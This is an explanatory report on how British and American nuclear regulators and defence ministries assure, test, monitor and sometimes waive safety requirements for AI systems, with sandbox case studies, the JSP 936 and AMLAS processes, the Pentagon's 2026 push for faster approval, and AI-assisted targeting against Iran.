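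The limits must come from something other than what the model has learned. A few lines of conventional code could cap its output, or a mechanical stop could prevent the valve from closing too far. A model that jumped between two safe settings every few seconds could wear out the pump or crack the pipes, so the engineers might also need to limit how fast the settings change. They would need to show that the heat never exceeds 2,100 kilowatts, even when other equipment has failed.

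All of this is ordinary engineering. It requires no knowledge of how the model was trained or why it chose a setting, and the plant keeps running the same way whether the choice was good or bad.

Bounded outputs still don't justify using the AI. As NCC Group points out, a random number generator behind the same limits would pass the same test. The bounds help show that the risk is tolerable, but ALARP also requires the operator to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative. In the cooling loop, a simple controller that held the normal settings would keep the outlet at 45°C, while the model might sometimes let it reach 85°C. The operator needs to show a benefit that makes up for that smaller margin, such as steadier temperatures that put less stress on the pipes.

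That evidence is much easier to get than evidence of high reliability. A trial of a few months against the old controller could show whether temperatures are steadier on average. If the trial were misleading, the pipes would wear faster than expected, but the water would still leave below 90°C.

The tolerance claim suits AI that improves efficiency or reduces wear, but it cannot support AI that the plant depends on to prevent an accident. A function that shuts down a reactor has two outputs, trip and don't trip, and "don't trip" is dangerous whenever the pressure is too high, so no bound can make both outputs safe. Even for optimisation, tighter limits are easier to justify but leave the model less room to do anything useful.

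### What the route map asks for next

Adelard recommends that the industry begin with AI that has no effect on safety functions, such as maintenance prediction. Next would come safety-related uses that conventional equipment can bound and monitor, then uses that are hard to monitor but have mild consequences or a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical uses would come last, under restrictions such as a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision. Adelard wants research on all four stages at once, since they share the same problems with data, hazard analysis and human factors.

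To show which systems need the most trust, they use a grid.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures easy to detect | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures hard to detect | Low | Medium | High |

The grid leaves out how often the AI fails, because Adelard thinks this may be too hard to estimate. It therefore omits half of what engineers usually mean by risk. The grid can help a regulator decide which applications to examine most closely. But an operator whose plant has a numerical risk threshold cannot use it to show that a system stays below that threshold, and would still need a probability, most likely from the conventional equipment around the model.

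The timetable has three overlapping phases. The first takes one to two years and identifies gaps. In the second, lasting up to five years, the first AI components would be accepted for undemanding uses. In the third, at three to ten years, more critical systems would become justifiable, including some in control rooms. Adelard first drew up this plan in 2021 and judges that the industry is still early in the first phase. It adds that the pace depends on how much the industry wants AI.

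Adelard's list of 11 research priorities starts with a survey of what nuclear companies want to use AI for, which suggests that little is known about demand. It also calls for a set of principles for the UK industry. Many organisations have published principles for trustworthy AI, but Adelard finds very little in them about how to apply them to a particular system. It wants each principle broken down into claims, with a description of the evidence that would support each claim. Other priorities include the limits of testing, the long-term risks from training data and the skills that operators will need.

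Adelard suggests that regulators consider replacing production excellence and independent confidence-building measures, the two parts of the usual justification for nuclear software, with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence about specific properties of the system. This would change British practice considerably. It would avoid asking AI developers to prove that they followed good practice before anyone has agreed what it is, but it would also remove a safeguard that does not depend on the quality of the argument. A persuasive safety case can still be wrong, and independent examiners sometimes find faults that it did not address.

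### Canada, the United States and the international bodies

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper groups AI uses into four boxes according to how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. According to ONR, it sets out high-level principles on engineering practice, human and organisational factors, system architecture, managing a system over its life and documenting the safety argument. Adelard designed its own risk grids so that ONR could map systems onto the four boxes.

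The joint paper also argues for protection outside the model. In a passage that NCC Group reproduces, the three regulators warn that staff may distrust and second-guess an AI system, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it. They suggest traditional software as a guardrail, better training, and alarms that signal questionable performance.

The American regulator, the NRC, published an *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* in May 2023. The four autonomy levels that NCC Group proposes resemble those in the American plan, so the two countries at least sort AI uses in a similar way. It is less clear how far they agree on the evidence needed at each level, partly because the joint principles are so general.

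The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear cooperation, has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers current uses, data, explainability and the interface with operators. According to ONR, the IAEA was preparing another document in April 2026, on the safety and security implications of AI.

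Among general standards, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, comes closest to the problem. It follows the terms of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard behind the SILs, and as NCC Group summarises it, it covers three situations:

- AI carries out part of a safety function, for example by helping to decide when to shut a machine down.
- Conventional safety functions protect equipment that an AI controls.
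- Engineers use AI as a tool while developing a safety function.

NCC Group considers ISO/PAS 8800, the AI guidance for road vehicles, useful to nuclear engineers although it does not apply to them directly. Adelard does not think any of the AI standards are mature enough to be a solid basis for judging a deployed system. It advises the industry to discourage premature standards and concentrate on developing good practice.

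British law makes this less of an obstacle than it would be elsewhere. It sets goals, such as reducing risk to ALARP, and mostly leaves operators to choose how to meet them. ONR argues that this suits AI better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up with new technology. The argument has some merit, but regulators often judge whether a company has met such goals by looking at established good practice. ONR accepts that good practice for AI is only emerging and that extensive use has yet to validate it. Until good practice is established, individual inspectors will rely more on their own judgement.

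### Trials in the regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators examine a proposed technology together before anyone applies for permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency ran a pilot on two AI applications in 2023. Its lessons were fairly general. New data with a different amount of noise could make a model perform worse, and a model that used several streams of data would be less sensitive to small changes in one of them. Operators should also watch for drift caused by changes in the plant, such as ageing motors.

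A second, more detailed round ran for seven months until March 2026 and brought in the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. All the applications used fixed image-analysis models trained on labelled examples.

**Weld inspection.** Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station are interested in using AI to read radiographs of welds, which people do now. A missed defect could lead to a radioactive leak. In the proposed process, one model would separate clear radiographs from those with defects, and another would sort the defects into acceptable ones and ones that need action. A qualified radiographer would review every radiograph with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new power station.

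The target is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence, which ONR gives as the current industry standard. A developer could meet it with a fairly small test, a perfect score on 29 representative defects, because a model that detects exactly 90% of defects would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

A model that only just met the target would miss one defect in ten. Suppose that 20 radiographs in 1,000 show an actionable defect. The model would clear two of them, and a radiographer who rechecked one in ten cleared films would find an average of 0.2 of these. Nearly all the missed defects would get through, so the case for safety would depend heavily on other layers of protection and on whether the present process does any better.

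Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, and Nuclear Restoration Services, which decommissions old reactors, brought two waste applications. In one, a camera films drops of radioactive sludge and a model traces how their outline changes. Established formulas turn the measurements into an estimate of how runny the sludge is, and a qualified person uses that estimate to decide how full to fill a waste container. The provisional goal is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. This is demanding, because a model that was right about 90% of drops would fall short in about one set in 36, assuming independent errors. Sellafield has published a possible saving of £100 million to £500 million.

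In the other application, a model identifies particular items in mixed waste so that the site can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste. Staff currently do this by eye and with gamma checks, and have sent no waste to the wrong category. The model detects about 80% of the items. ONR reports that the aim is to work faster without losing accuracy, and that a conventional gamma detector would verify the radioactivity of the items the model identifies.

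That check would catch items the model had picked out wrongly. If the detector examines only the items the model picks out, it would not find the 20% that the model overlooks. The published description does not explain how the process would find them, and this seems to be the biggest gap in the proposal as described.

### Where the mock safety case ran into trouble

The participants drafted part of a mock safety case for each application, arguing that the requirements were defined well enough, that the system met them at the start and that it would keep meeting them. Each part of the argument raised problems.

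The requirements must specify how many false alarms are acceptable in return for fewer missed defects. The weld target covers only missed defects. The developers trained and tested the weld models only on images of defects, so the tests could not show how often the models would flag a sound weld. ONR notes more generally that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes it hard to say what counts as a failure.

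Evidence that the system works at the start was scarce because the nuclear industry makes few bad welds and so has few images of them. Developers could use defects from other industries or artificial images, but they would then have to show that these resemble real defects in nuclear welds. Outside suppliers may also refuse to share training data because it is their intellectual property. The site operator would remain legally accountable either way, and few people in the sector have the skills to question a supplier's claims.

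Keeping the system safe over time was the hardest part to settle, and the British sources do not quite agree on how to do it. ONR says that not every change needs complete revalidation and wants a method for deciding which ones do. NCC Group thinks any retraining probably requires complete revalidation. The two views are compatible if ONR means changes that leave the model alone, such as replacing a cable, but not if an operator hopes to retrain a model every year and repeat only some of the tests.

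ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as experience accumulates. In waste sorting, for instance, staff could recheck every item at first and count the mistakes. The operator would have to plan for this when designing the facility, or the extra checks might be impossible to remove later.

The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR cautions that it had limited information and that much would depend on the detailed designs. The project also had the stated aim of accelerating the use of AI, and ministers want regulators to support growth. The finding is credible for the narrow image classifiers it covers, whose outputs a person can check fairly easily and some of which had only a small role in keeping the plant safe. It is weak evidence about language models or controllers that act on their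 own.

### What plants use today

ONR, citing the IAEA, says operational use of AI is still limited, particularly where it supports a safety-related function. The sandbox applications were all still in development, and the sludge model had no training set yet. Many of the uses companies propose are in design and maintenance, where staff have time to check an output before relying on it. ONR has been trying out language models to help with its own regulatory work.

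AI may also reach plants without anyone making a case for it. NCC Group expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. An operator that had never approved an AI system could buy an ordinary controller whose software was partly written by a language model.

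## How defence ministries extend their safety rules to AI

British and American defence officials mostly hold that existing safety duties cover AI and that it doesn't need a separate regime. Whatever technology a weapon contains, an accountable person must identify its hazards, show that the risk is acceptable and keep checking once it is in service. They think AI changes the evidence needed to carry out those duties, so the ministries have added requirements on data, testing and monitoring to their existing rules.

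Defence ministries have good practical reasons to extend their existing safety rules to AI. An armed drone that recognises targets with a neural network also has a motor, a battery and a warhead, so its programme would need a safety case anyway. If a different office handled the neural network under different rules, both offices could miss some hazards, such as a model that misjudges the drone's height and arms the warhead too early. The weakness of this approach is that engineers may not be able to produce the extra evidence needed for the neural network.

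### Who is responsible under JSP 936

The main British document is the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It covers systems ranging from target-recognition software to language models in personnel offices, but excludes search engines, predictive text and office assistants whose output carries little risk. MOD's view is that almost any concept could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how a team builds and controls it, and the directive does not list permitted or forbidden systems.

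JSP 936 supplements older documents. Defence Standard 00-056 still governs the safety of whole systems, and Defence Standard 00-055 still governs the safety of their software.

Each large organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, a yearly statement of that assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

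This officer does not replace the people responsible for safety. The Senior Responsible Owner and the User still sign the safety case as they would for any other equipment, so one weapon can have parallel chains of responsibility for ethics and safety. MOD tries to limit the duplication by letting a safety or quality manager also act as a project's ethics manager, if that person is competent and independent enough. It also spreads responsibility beyond the operator. For example, the person responsible for the correctness of the training data must be named and must accept that responsibility.

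### How the level of risk decides who approves

At the start of a project, the team assesses its ethical risk by combining impact and likelihood. The rating determines how far up the ministry the team must refer the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | the Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
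| Moderate or minor | the organisation running the project, which may delegate |

The American matrix in MIL-STD-882E similarly requires a more senior signature for higher risks. But MOD also sets limits that no one can waive. A team must halt a system that is causing severe harm until it can manage the risk, and MOD must not use AI at all for an application where the assurance itself is too uncertain.

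The rating depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. Suppose a model that suggests targets would be rated severe on its own, but the team rates it moderate because an analyst checks every suggestion. If the analyst has only ten seconds for each one, the rating is wrong, and it has kept the project from senior people who might have asked how long the analyst had. Safety engineers have the same problem when they use residual risk for ordinary equipment, but it is more serious for AI because teams rely so heavily on human checks to lower the rating.

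### What evidence JSP 936 asks for

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that engineers often cannot trace machine learning requirements below the broad level. Instead, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together achieve what the broad requirement intended. The team must also analyse hazards, which should include failures in the data such as mislabelled images, and report any new hazard to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system. For AI components with a major risk or worse, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

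Teams must keep separate data for training, for testing during development and for final verification by a separate team. The data should be relevant to the intended use, complete, accurate and balanced. Balancing the data may mean including rare things more often than they occur in use, which helps the model learn to recognise them but can distort a test.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of empty scenes. If half the test images contain a vehicle, 95% of its alarms are right. If only one scene in a hundred contains a vehicle when the detector is in use, 1,000 scenes produce on average 9.5 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only 16% are right. A team that reports the 95% figure from testing therefore has to work out the figure for actual use before anyone relies on an alarm.

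Verification data should come from a separate collection "where possible". Because this is a recommendation, a team can instead split a single collection into three parts, provided the parts have the same characteristics. The problem NCC Group raised about test sets that share a source with the training data can therefore still arise.

The team must define the model's **operational design domain**, the conditions in which it has shown acceptable performance, and must limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. Testing must cover the edges of this domain as well as the middle. A driverless lorry designed for civilian roads needs further tests for the different conditions of military use, including an enemy trying to fool its sensors.

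The team must also show that the system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain. MOD accepts that probably nobody can identify all such inputs, so tests can only sample them. A stronger argument would need the system to detect that it has left its domain and respond safely. For a weapon under attack, the safe response may be to keep working in a limited way instead of shutting down.

Once the system is in use, its operators must check at an "appropriate rate" that it remains within its domain and still performs acceptably. Developers who update a model must test both its existing and new behaviour. This seems less strict than NCC Group's view that any retraining probably requires complete revalidation.

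Monitoring also needs the supplier's cooperation. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that contracts do not yet reflect the duty and that Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI. A ministry that bought a model without securing access to the data behind it could detect a decline in performance but have no practical way to fix it.

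JSP 936 sets no required failure rate or test set size, only a standard of confidence "commensurate" with the risk. No single number would suit both a personnel chatbot and a missile, and a weapon's own risk threshold can supply the number for that weapon. But two teams with similar systems may reach very different views of how much evidence is enough. MOD described much of the directive as something to aim for, because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. A toolkit for assessing ethical risk has since appeared in a list of *Supporting Resources* on military AI ethics. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, written after March 2026, still treats JSP 936 as the main British framework. MOD promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

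### What the aviation regulator wants from designers

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates Britain's military aircraft, issued a notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (October 2025), on AI that could affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. The authority sees AI as conceptually no different from any other way of developing a system, because the designer has to provide enough evidence of the right type. However, it says that general rules cannot currently resolve the differences between AI and ordinary software unless the design of the surrounding system helps.

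For early applications, the authority recommends training on large, high-quality labelled datasets and then freezing the model before installing it. Systems that adjust themselves in flight would face significant certification problems. The authority also wants designers to reduce the AI's criticality, meaning how much harm its failure could cause.

Suppose a neural network adjusts an engine's fuel flow to save fuel. If nothing else limits the engine's speed, a bad output could make a turbine disc burst, so the network would need safety evidence strong enough for a system whose failure could kill people. If a conventional limiter independently cuts the fuel at a fixed speed, most of the evidence for that hazard can come from the limiter, which engineers know how to verify. The network would still need some assurance, because an error that kept triggering the limiter could leave the crew without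 enough thrust.

The authority says that deterministic testing cannot feasibly verify correct performance in all foreseeable operating conditions, that the same is true of complex conventional software, and that testing is no substitute for a disciplined development process. The argument is sound for conventional software, because the process catches many of the faults that tests miss. Machine learning has no agreed standard for that process, so applicants cannot rely on tests or process alone. This explains the notice's heavy emphasis on reducing criticality.

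An applicant with a certified aircraft should agree its approach to AI with the authority through a formal review item. For smaller drones, scrutiny depends on the risk to the lives of people not flying them, and a drone with weak assurance may need manual overrides or a kill switch. Where no suitable AI standard exists, the safety case still applies, but the applicant must keep looking in service for evidence that the aircraft is less safe than claimed.

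### AMLAS, step by step

The Military Aviation Authority suggests methods including Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which engineers at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety case. Suppose a team is building a delivery drone that must not land on anyone, and its camera uses a neural network to detect people.

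1. **Scoping.** The team starts from the hazard to the whole system, a drone striking a person, and works out what the network has to contribute. The requirement might be to detect anyone within 10 metres of the landing point while the drone is still 30 metres up, in time for it to abandon the landing.
2. **Safety requirements for the model.** The team turns this into measurable terms. One requirement covers performance, such as detecting at least 98% of people. Others cover robustness, such as doing so in rain, at dusk and when the person is lying down. If someone is on the pad in one landing in 1,000, a 2% miss rate means a landing on a person about once in 50,000 landings, and the team has to show that this is tolerable or add another safeguard.
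3. **Data management.** The team writes requirements for the data, collects it and checks it against the same four properties that JSP 936 uses. MOD took them from a 2021 paper that two of the AMLAS authors helped to write. If the data include nobody lying down, the team has to collect more or explain the gap.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models, compare them on internal test data and record the reasons for their choices. A model with slightly lower accuracy might be the better choice if it copes with rain more reliably.
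5. **Model verification.** People with enough independence from the developers check the model against each safety requirement, using data that the developers have not seen. Testing is the usual method, though mathematical proof can support some requirements.
6. **Deployment.** The team puts the network into the drone and checks that the whole system copes with its mistakes, for instance when it loses sight of a person for several frames. It also checks that the assumptions from earlier stages hold in flight.

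If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. The method makes gaps easy to find because a reviewer can ask for the record behind any claim. It works best with models that stop learning before deployment, which the aviation authority also recommends. The method does not determine how much evidence is enough. A team could fill in every template and still have been wrong to choose 98%, or have tested the model on people who look nothing like those at a forward base.

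### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has a specific rule for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It applies because of what the weapon does, whether or not it uses machine learning.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. The British wording, "meaningful human control", sounds stricter, but the Ministry of Defence says that how to achieve it depends on the context.

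Developers must show through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. The design should also make unintended engagements unlikely and limit the damage if one happens. If the weapon changes after testing, including through learning, it needs testing again.

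Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must also approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time.

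This senior review does not cover a model that recommends targets to a human, because the human selects and engages them. The model therefore gets less senior scrutiny than a missile that selects its own targets, even though an officer who approves a suggestion every few seconds may contribute little judgment. The model still needs a safety analysis under MIL-STD-882E, but a lighter one.

### Testing and buying AI for the Pentagon

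The Pentagon's binding 2020 instruction on testing covers software in general and encourages automated tests that teams can repeat as they release new versions. In 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads on AI across the department, added guidance specific to AI. Under this guidance, teams should set performance criteria for systems whose outputs vary, and find out how performance changes across the conditions of use. For a vehicle detector, that would mean reporting results separately for desert, forest, night and snow, since a good average can hide a complete failure in snow.

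Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether a programme office could work from these documents. They followed two invented programmes through the planning stage of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. One was a targeting aid that combines images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person, and the other was conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each concern, they judged whether the documents gave explicit, partial or no practical support. The guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner but less helpful for the targeting aid.

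| Concern | Support for the targeting aid | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | the AI detail is outside the core instructions |
| Data | Partial | no minimum content on origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | no record linking each release to its data and model |
| Updates and decline in performance | Partial | no clear triggers for retraining |
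| Human oversight | Partial | no standard point at which someone reviews it |

If the targeting aid picked out the wrong building, the gap in traceability could leave investigators unable to tell whether the cause was a hacker, corrupted training data or an outside component. The gap in data could prevent the programme from retraining the model. Even the good result on testing depends on an office knowing that the supplementary guidance exists.

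Lugo and Davis recommend adding a sub-path for AI to the existing route, with clearer contents for its planning documents, rather than creating a new system. Their results fit the official view that the old framework is a workable base. However, one person did all the ratings, and the programmes were imaginary. The study identifies where the written rules leave teams to improvise but does not measure how well real teams do so.

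Since January 2026, American programme offices have also had to work faster. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that calls for an "AI-first" force and requires the department's models to be no more than 30 days behind the newest ones. The memorandum does not abolish safety analysis, but if each new model needs new tests for each use, a month leaves very little time to run them.

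### Human control of nuclear weapons

For nuclear weapons, the rules on AI concern human control over their use. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Britain promised in 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control however it uses AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

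These commitments rule out a computer that launches weapons by itself, but they do much less about a model that helps detect attacks. If the model falsely detects incoming missiles, a president may have minutes to decide how to respond, with no independent way to check. The 2022 policy covers warning systems through the word "informing", but it does not specify how reliable they must be.

Since 1968, the American standard has been that a component fault in normal conditions should have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a premature detonation over a warhead's lifetime. The commitments on human control contain no comparable figure for false warnings. Such a figure would also be harder to support, because no real attack has ever tested the warning system and the figure would depend partly on the enemy's future behaviour.

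### How far people follow the rules

The best evidence on practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviews the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy. The policy rests on six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks.

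The auditors surveyed officials on ten projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the counts:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

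The six may not be bad news, since a safety team should find risks. The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because a fielded model can get worse without a visible fault. However, some projects were still at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps on the tenets. Ten projects are also too few to give a reliable rate for all 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026. The counts concern the tenets, so they don't show whether the teams had done the hazard analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires.

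The central office looked weaker. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four of those parts told the auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has met again since, but without a charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet.

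The status of the tenets probably explains some of this. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that they come from a memorandum rather than a formal department instruction. A programme manager with a tight deadline has more reason to work on getting a signature that MIL-STD-882E requires than on following a principle nobody checks. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write the charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. It had already told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

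No outside audit of JSP 936 on this scale has appeared. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) was written by the ministry's own senior AI officers. It records that each major organisation has now appointed such an officer, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments show that somebody is accountable, but not that any particular system has passed the tests JSP 936 requires. The ministry itself presents the report as the start of a longer process.

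*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, identifies eight areas of difficulty in putting the requirements of JSP 936 into practice. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary of the paper, mentions the adequacy of evidence and argument, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive is a sound foundation but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. They studied the directive and not projects, so their paper cannot show how often the difficulties stop a team from complying. MOD had itself raised one of the difficulties in 2024, its lack of set competency profiles for AI-specific jobs.

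## The case for faster approval in defence and nuclear power

While some officials have been adding safety requirements for AI, others, mostly in Washington, have argued that slow approval is itself dangerous. Since 2025 their argument has changed how the Pentagon buys AI and how the United States regulates nuclear power. The two changes are connected because the data centres that run AI need a lot of electricity, and the Trump administration wants new reactors to supply some of it.

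### Why delay can cost lives

Safety engineers count the harm that a machine might do in use, but rarely the harm that continues while people wait for it, such as soldiers killed by drones that a better detector would have spotted, or deaths from the smoke of coal plants that a delayed reactor would have replaced. Officials also have a reason to wait, because they may lose their jobs for approving a dangerous system, while nobody holds an inquiry when a good one arrives three years late. Regulators add rules after accidents, and few people have a reason to remove the old ones.

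Suppose a new drone detector would save two lives a month and thorough testing would take six months, so 12 people would die because of the wait. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the detector has a fault that the tests would catch, and that without testing the fault would kill 50 people before anyone noticed. Using the detector at once would then cause 5 deaths on average, so the army should not wait. If the fault would kill 300 people, the average would be 30 deaths and the army should test first.

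More testing is not always safer. Whether it is safer in a given case depends on estimates, and the chance of an undiscovered fault is particularly hard to estimate for machine learning. A middle course is to give the detector to a few units and watch it closely.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this reasoning to the whole military in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 setting out AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk. In effect, he assumes the result of the detector calculation for every system, from office chatbots to targeting software, without doing the calculation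 for each one.

Commercial models improve within months, so a military that takes two years to approve one will always be using an old model. When an enemy learns to fool a system, its users need an update quickly. Hegseth wants developers to collect operators' feedback within days and change the software faster than the enemy can adapt. Slow approval can leave soldiers with a less safe system, because a known fault stays in it while the fix waits.

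The strategy has seven "pace-setting" projects. One develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Users had to demonstrate each project within six months, and project leaders report monthly on how fast they are deploying. Hegseth also ordered measures of usage and mission impact, but none specifically of errors or accidents.

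His 30-day target for new models is partly a rule about contracts. He told the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. A supplier that wants the work therefore has to support quick updates, which helps when a fix is urgent. But the 30 days start at public release, and the company's own tests may not cover targeting or intelligence work.

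### What the Pentagon can and cannot waive

Hegseth named test and evaluation, certification and security approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board under the under secretary for research and engineering, which can waive non-statutory requirements. The board meets monthly, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

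The board may waive requirements the department made, but not those Congress wrote into law. The strategy does not list which requirements the board may waive, but most of the safety rules that apply to AI are the department's own.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E | department standard | apparently yes |
| Senior signature for serious and high risks | department instruction | apparently yes |
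| Responsible-AI tenets | department memorandum | apparently yes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | department directive with its own waiver | apparently yes |
| Operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production | statute | no |
| Law of war | treaties and statute | no |

The power to waive a rule does not show that anyone has used it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has, because the strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions.

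The statutory testing rule also does not cover all military AI. Congress allowed programmes on the Software Acquisition Pathway to avoid the rules for major weapons programmes. A missile with a neural network in its seeker must still pass operational testing before full production, but a targeting program that runs on ordinary computers may not have to, even if it influences far more strikes.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Congress had created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said an internal review had found that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Some of the work may have been redundant, since each armed service has its own test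 organisation. But those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons, and the central office had only recently published a manual on testing AI-enabled systems.

Congress was in some ways more cautious in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, three weeks before the strategy. It kept the testing office and the duty to test major weapons. It told the department to form a team to assess AI models and write a common framework for judging them. The framework is due by June 2027, about 17 months after Hegseth ordered monthly model updates. Congress also required the department to notify it when officials waive the review of autonomous weapons. But the same act loosened many purchasing rules, so Congress was not opposed to speed in general.

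### Choosing targets in Operation Epic Fury

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the strategy appeared. Its main AI tool in Operation Epic Fury was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone footage. It now combines satellite images, intercepted messages and other data, helps staff pick targets and suggests which weapons to use. Because the system was in service before January 2026, the war is a test of fast AI-assisted targeting in general, not of Hegseth's memorandum.

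Most of the published numbers measure the pace of the bombing. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* cites US Central Command, which ran the campaign, as saying that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) gives about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in six days. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate by the think tank CSIS that the pace after three weeks was 300 to 500 targets a day.

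These numbers are weak evidence of what AI contributed. If the military struck 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in six days, it averaged only about 200 a day over the next five. The first day was more intense partly because planners had prepared the targets beforehand. It is also easy to confuse targets that Maven helped process with targets an AI chose. NDTV credits the system with more than 1,000 "strike options" on the first day, but people still decided on the strikes. Central Command's spokesman told Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers make better decisions faster.

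Officials who took part in a later Pentagon inquiry said that in past wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they said, Maven did much of that work in minutes. This is good evidence that the software saves time, but not that the lists were as accurate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when journalists asked how Maven had performed.

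Less is clear about language models. According to HSToday, Reuters cited one source who said the military had used Anthropic's model Claude during the strikes, but the model's exact role is classified. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out in February, before the strikes began, over the company's limits on the model's use. HSToday also describes the operation as the first combat use of AI in active targeting, which seems to be wrong if Maven was already identifying targets in Syria in 2019.

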